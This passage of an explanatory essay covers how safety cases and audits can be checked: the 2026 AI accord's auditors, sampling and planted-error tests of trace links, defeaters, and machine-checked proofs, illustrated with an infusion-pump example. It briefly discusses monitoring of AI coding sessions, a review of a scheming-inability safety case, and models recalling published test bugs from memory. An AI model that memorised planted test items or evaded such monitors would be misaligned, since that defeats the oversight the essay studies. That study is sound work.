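They mainly criticize research proposals, and they acknowledge that the testing methods in that literature are rigorous. The engine comparison is also limited, because engineers know in some detail why a thicker fan blade survives a bird strike, while AI developers know much less about which training decisions make a model safe. A full record of careful decisions would therefore show that the team was careful, but it would show less about the model than the same record would about an engine. It would still help answer some questions. For example, a developer that had recorded its training pressure on the chain of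 thought during training would not have had to investigate the matter when METR asked.

Feakins and colleagues discuss Ryan Greenblatt's argument that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. They reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. The two sides are closer than they sound, since both object to a document that starts from its conclusion.

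### What the new outside auditors will check

These reviews have depended on developers choosing to publish their arguments or invite outsiders in. On September 29, 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI promised to hire outsiders when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

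Officials met company representatives on December 3 to set dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by December 31. The companies also committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027.

The accord is more specific about the auditor's job, which will be to assess whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

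That wording requires more than checking that procedures exist on paper. To find out whether a monitor works, an auditor would have to test it, for example by planting known problems and counting how many it catches. Such a test might well have found the eleven-month classifier gap. But the wording also allows a much lighter check, in which the auditor reads the logs and confirms that the monitor was switched on.

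The accord also doesn't ask auditors to do what Barrett's team and METR did, which was to judge whether a company's evidence supports its claim that a model is safe. The phrase "as intended" lets the company decide what is intended, so the audit is closer to verification than to validation. If a company designs a monitor to read one session in ten, an auditor can confirm that it does without judging whether one in ten is enough. METR raised that question in March, when it recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of internal coding sessions from 10% to nearly all of them.

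NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, and that it contains no penalties. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, adds that it sets no single testing method. The audited companies will help write the audit rules, because they have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

People who sell audits have noticed the gap. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), another auditor argues that without rules, careless firms will undercut careful ones. Both would gain from regulation of their market, but the concern is reasonable, because a company choosing between an auditor who reads logs and one who plants faults will find the first cheaper and less likely to embarrass it.

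Thorough reviews are also slow. METR spent March 6 to April 27 reviewing one section of one Anthropic report, even though it already knew the company well. Under the White House's dates, an auditor who starts on December 31 would have one month before the target date for each company's board committee to review compliance with the accord.

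## Checks that make a trace link count as evidence

An auditor with one month cannot read both ends of every link in a large table. At the earlier pace of an hour per link, 2,000 links would take 50 working weeks. The auditor has to choose which links to read, and that choice determines how much can be concluded from a clean result.

### Sampling links at random

If 5% of the links in a table were wrong, the chance that 59 links picked at random would all be right is

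0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

An auditor who checks 59 links and finds no errors can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the table's links are wrong. The check takes about a week and a half. In the fault-code project that Niu and colleagues studied, about 10% of the links were invalid. A sample of 59 from that project would have contained six invalid links on average, and would have contained none only about 0.2% of the time.

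Wrong links often cluster, which affects the calculation if the auditor picks whole rows but not if they pick single links at random from the whole table. If the developer chooses the links, the result is almost worthless. Drawing a fresh sample after a bad one also weakens the result, because a table with 5% wrong links would pass at least one of three such draws about 14% of the time. An auditor willing to tolerate one bad link should decide that beforehand and check 93 links instead of 59.

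Even if a sample of 59 links contains no errors, a table of 2,000 could still have up to about 100 wrong links. The sample is also weak evidence about any particular link. If the infusion pump's table had 2,000 links, the chance of sampling the one from R3 to T12 would be only about 3%. The links behind the worst hazards should therefore all be reviewed. If there were 120 of them, reading them all and sampling 59 of the rest would take 179 hours, or about four and a half weeks.

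A sample drawn from the table can't reveal links missing from it. To find those, the auditor has to pick hazards or requirements at random and search the project's documents for items that should be in their rows, which takes longer.

### Planting false links

The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognizes every wrong link. If the auditor catches only 70% of them, finding none in a sample of 59 links rules out error rates above about 7%, not 5%. One way to measure the catch rate is to plant false links in a copy of the table and count how many the auditor finds.

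Suppose they find 14 of 20 planted links, along with 21 genuine errors. They have caught 70% of the planted links, so the number of genuine errors in the links they reviewed is probably about

21 / 0.70 = 30

and about nine remain. Twenty planted links give only a rough answer. The true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%, which would leave between 3 and 25 errors.

The planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as the real ones. Anyone who reads the titles will notice if the air-bubble requirement points to the battery monitor. The pump's actual flaw is harder to find because D7 is the right part and only its checking interval is wrong. A fair test would need several errors of that kind, written by an engineer who knows the product. Somebody also has to keep the planted links out of the real file.

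Anthropic ran a similar test with software bugs instead of trace links. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes how the company gave its model Claude Mythos 5 old source code containing 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the code was supposed to follow. The model's code review found 11 of the bugs when it had to work out the rules for itself and 20 when the researchers told it the rules. When the model instead wrote informal proofs that the code was correct, telling it the rules raised the number from 8 to all 21.

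This suggests a row with a precise requirement and a written reason is easier to check than one with only identifiers. The test involved a language model reading code, so the gain for people checking links could be quite different.

The test also shows why planted errors need to be new. When asked about the bugs without being shown any code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled 8 to 10 of the 10 bugs that had become public by the end of 2024. Human reviewers may also remember planted links that are reused from the year before.

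### Who checks, and what they can see

Planted errors can also show how much a second reviewer adds. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30 of 100 planted bad links. If they work independently, their misses should overlap on about 9 links. If the second reviewer sees the first one's verdicts and tends to trust them, the overlap might be 25, so the second review catches only 5 more errors.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers assess the main questions on their own before reading the developer's answers or discussing them with each other. The reviewers also set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, an approach they took from Leveson to counter confirmation bias. This approach makes the review somewhat one-sided, but the developer has already argued that the system is safe.

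An independent reviewer can do little without access to the underlying evidence. A reviewer who gets only the pump's table can check only that its cells are full. To judge the bubble row, the reviewer needs D7's design document, the recorded results of T12 and somebody who can answer questions. When evidence has to stay confidential, Barrett and colleagues want the developer to disclose that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions.

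Outside reviewers are also typically involved only now and then, mostly toward the end, when a redesign is expensive, according to *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020). Under the method it proposes, developers look for doubts throughout the work.

### Defeaters and counter-cases

A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine a step of a safety case. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, such as T12 measuring the pump's alarm instead of its motor. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a measurement showing that fluid keeps moving for 1.5 seconds after a bubble arrives.

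Bloomfield and Rushby compare the search for defeaters to the search for hazards and want developers to document it just as carefully. For each piece of evidence, somebody has to explain why it supports the claim and whether it would look any different if the claim were false. One measure they suggest for this is

(P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c))

Here P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | ¬c) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A result near zero means that the evidence is nearly worthless. With the invented figures used earlier, a full matrix scores

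(0.98 − 0.95) / (0.98 + 0.95) ≈ 0.02

and the real check scores

(0.98 − 0.20) / (0.98 + 0.20) ≈ 0.66

Bloomfield and Rushby don't generally recommend calculating such figures for a real system. They think rating the probabilities as low, medium or high is usually enough to expose weak evidence.

Their example concerns a test oracle, which is whatever a team uses to decide whether a test result is correct. The team's evidence that the oracle is sound is that it worked well on the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, the old results show nothing about how the oracle performs on the changed requirements. A bare link to those results would not prompt anyone to check for such changes.

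The method also requires developers to justify how claims combine. Suppose the pump has three verified protections against air in the line. Together they show that the hazard is under control only if they cover every way air can get in, so the developer needs evidence of that coverage too. Until that evidence exists, the developer can add a claim that marks the gap, much like leaving a cell empty in a matrix.

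A safety case is not complete until its developers have either dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt, according to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). This makes it harder to ignore a known problem, but people can still game the rule by raising weak doubts and dismissing them. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording why each doubt is there, how serious it is, and the reason for any dismissal. A reviewer can then check whether the list contains any doubt that could have defeated the case, although the record doesn't help with doubts that nobody thought of.

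One way to find more of them is to write a counter-case, which argues against the claim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) observes that all safety engineers question their own arguments, but often without writing the doubts down. A counter-case records those doubts. Barrett's team wrote three about DeepMind's safety case, arguing that the tests could not support the conclusion, that DeepMind had relied too heavily on human oversight, and that tests of a model are not enough without evidence about how the company develops and manages it.

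This is good evidence that the method finds weak arguments, but Barrett and colleagues don't report any change that DeepMind made as a result, so it isn't evidence that the method makes a system safer. A full review also takes a lot of work; theirs took four person-months for a single round.

### Links that break the build

Checked links still go out of date. *ReqToCode* (Schlathölter, 2026) proposes putting them in the program's source code so that some broken links stop the software from building. The build turns source code into a working program, and it fails if the code refers to something that doesn't exist.

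ReqToCode reads the project's list of requirements and generates a small code element for each one. The pump's stopping function refers to the element for R3, and so does its test. If the team later retires R3, the tool first marks the element as deprecated, which produces a warning wherever the code uses it. After a grace period, the tool deletes the element, and any code that still refers to it fails to build until the team fixes it. An ordinary comment that mentions R3 would cause neither the warning nor the build failure.

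The build doesn't fail when a requirement's wording changes but its name doesn't. If the developer shortens R3's limit from one second to half a second, the program still builds. The tool instead compares when the requirement and the code were last changed. If the requirement is newer, the tool warns that the code may be out of date, and it gives a similar warning if the code is newer. One of the two is nearly always newer, so a simple comparison of dates would flag most links, and engineers might end up clearing these warnings in bulk too.

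ReqToCode can calculate coverage for any saved version of the software, so teams would not have to rush to assemble a table before an audit. But Schlathölter acknowledges that the tool does not check whether the code meets the requirement. A programmer could refer to R3 in a function that never stops the motor, or implement R3 and forget to refer to it. The tool's only reported use is in its own development, with no figures for errors caught or time saved. A safety-critical project would have to show that the tool is reliable enough before using it.

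A design change can undermine the reasoning behind a trace link even when the link is still correct. *Leveraging Traceability to Integrate Safety Analysis Artifacts into the Software Development Process* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2023) gives the example of a drone that must obtain data on restricted airspace when it flies itself. The original design checked the data continuously, while a cheaper one checks only when the drone plans a new flight path. Both designs bear on the requirement, so a link to either would be correct. But with the second design, the drone could enter an area that closed after it took off.

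Agrawal and Cleland-Huang propose linking the design to a hazard analysis that lists out-of-date airspace data as a possible fault. Replacing the design would then trigger a warning on that fault and on the part of the safety case that depends on it. The developer would have to record the reason for the change and the alternatives, and a safety analyst would decide whether the drone was still safe. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang illustrate the idea with prototypes but have not tested whether it helps analysts catch dangerous changes.

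### Machine-checked proof

The strongest kind of link is a proof checked by a computer. The developer states a property in a precise formal language, and a person or a language model writes a proof that the code has that property. A program called a proof checker then tests every step. As Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*, the checker rejects the proof if a model writes an invalid step, so the model doesn't have to be reliable. An assessor who accepts the checker, the stated property and the assumptions doesn't need to trust whoever made the link.

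Until recently, such proofs took too much expert work for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents work with Theorem, a verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs apply to the compiled code that a processor runs, so they don't depend on the compiler translating the source code correctly.

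Claude started from fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs and look for crashes. It turned each test into a mathematical statement that the program would not fail under given conditions, and then proved it. The proofs cover 239 entry points into the libraries, according to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that they run to 180 million lines. Nobody could review that much by hand, but a separate program called Rocq checked it all.

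The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs, some of which had survived years of testing. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Claude corrected bugs and then proved the corrected code. Of the checks described here, this one has the most direct evidence of improving products, although the number of bugs doesn't measure how much harm the corrections prevented.

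A proof doesn't show that the stated property is the right one. A library proved never to crash can still return the wrong answer. Even the pump's flawed bubble row could have a valid proof if the programmer measured R3's one second from when the software registers a bubble.

Metz explains in *Cyber Defence* that someone has to write a formal statement before anyone can prove it, and that designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong in use. A language model can also write the statement. Inc. Russia reports that June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that having a model write it can create a false sense of security. The statement is then like an unchecked cell in a trace table, except that it has a flawless proof.

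The other open question is whether the proof's assumptions hold. Anthropic's proofs cover programs that do one thing at a time on a particular type of processor, in a simplified model of the Linux operating system. Programs outside those limits need further evidence. *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that a proof about a model means little for safety unless a separate argument connects the model to the real software and hardware.

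Faults can also lie in code that the proof doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post by kirancodes, describes fuzz testing a verified version of the compression library zlib. The tests exposed a memory error in the runtime, the supporting software that the verified program needs in order to run.

Proofs are getting much faster and cheaper to produce. Inc. Russia describes an AI tool that verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for less than $500, a task that had previously taken three specialists five months. In *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, Category puts one hand-written proof about transaction fees at four person-weeks in July 2025, and expects that AI agents could now do more than 95% of such work.

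Proofs also need maintenance. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes code that had not changed in seven years but no longer passed the latest version of the proving tool. The code was still correct, and repairing the proof would have taken several days, so Ochem gave the job to an AI agent. Ochem's employer, AdaCore, sells proving tools and has an interest in making proof look practical, but reporting this maintenance work does little to serve that interest.

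### Repairing the bubble row

The pump's developer can fix the bubble row without a proof. The first step is to reword R3, which lets a programmer start timing too late. The new version requires the fluid to stop within 1 second after a bubble of 0.05 ml or more reaches the sensor. All the figures here are invented.

The engineer proposes that D7 check for air every 0.2 seconds instead of every 2. The software takes up to 0.1 seconds to respond, and the fluid takes up to 0.5 seconds to stop. In the worst case, the total is

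0.2 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.8 seconds

which is within the limit. A reviewer looking for defeaters then asks how long a small bubble stays in front of the sensor. At the pump's top rate of 1,200 ml an hour, fluid moves at a third of a millilitre per second, so the smallest bubble that matters passes in

0.05 / 0.333 ≈ 0.15 seconds

The bubble could pass the sensor between two checks, and would do so about a quarter of the time. The timing argument was sound for bubbles that D7 detects but did not cover those it misses. The engineer shortens the interval between checks to 0.1 seconds, so that every such bubble is in front of the sensor for at least one check. The worst case falls to 0.7 seconds.

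In that time the pump moves at most 0.23 ml. The shortest tube approved for use between the sensor and the patient holds 1 ml, so the air stays in the tube.

| Part of the row | Original | Repaired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirement (R3) | Stop the infusion within 1 second of detecting an air bubble | Stop the fluid within 1 second of a bubble of 0.05 ml or more reaching the sensor |
| Design (D7) | Bubble monitor, checks every 2 seconds | Bubble monitor, checks every 0.1 seconds |
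| Satisfaction argument | None | The fluid stops within 0.7 seconds, after moving at most 0.23 ml |
| Assumptions | None | Top rate of 1,200 ml an hour; sensor responds to every bubble of 0.05 ml; tube beyond it holds at least 1 ml |
| Test (T12) | One bubble; the alarm sounds | 300 bubbles at the top rate, at random moments; the fluid stops in time |
| Checked by | Nobody | H. Marsh, who designed neither D7 nor T12 and read both documents and the recorded timings |
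| Check again if | Not stated | R3, D7, the sensor, the motor, the top rate or the approved tubes change, or a hospital reports air in a line |

If the pump stops in time for all 300 bubbles, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails for fewer than 1% of bubbles under those conditions. The argument covers every moment at which a bubble could arrive, but it relies on assumed times, which the test checks.

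The developer should also run the new T12 on the old design, whose known flaw serves as a planted error. The old D7 checks only every 2 seconds, so at the top rate it would detect a bubble of this size about 7% of the time. If the old pump passes, something is wrong with the test.

A ward might still fit a shorter tube that the manufacturer has not approved. The developer could print a warning on the pump and record the remaining risk as a residual doubt, with the name of the person who accepted it.

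Each satisfaction argument on the West Coast railway took about five days. If the repair takes as long, it would take 2,000 working days for 400 requirements, but 150 for 30 rows that guard against fatal hazards.

Listing the triggers takes almost no effort by comparison. If a later release raises the pump's top rate to 2,000 ml an hour and nobody edits R3 or D7, a tool that tracks only those two items gives no warning. But at that rate the smallest bubble passes the sensor in 0.09 seconds and can again go undetected between checks. The repaired row lists the top rate as an assumption, so the change prompts somebody to recheck the calculation before the new pump reaches a ward.
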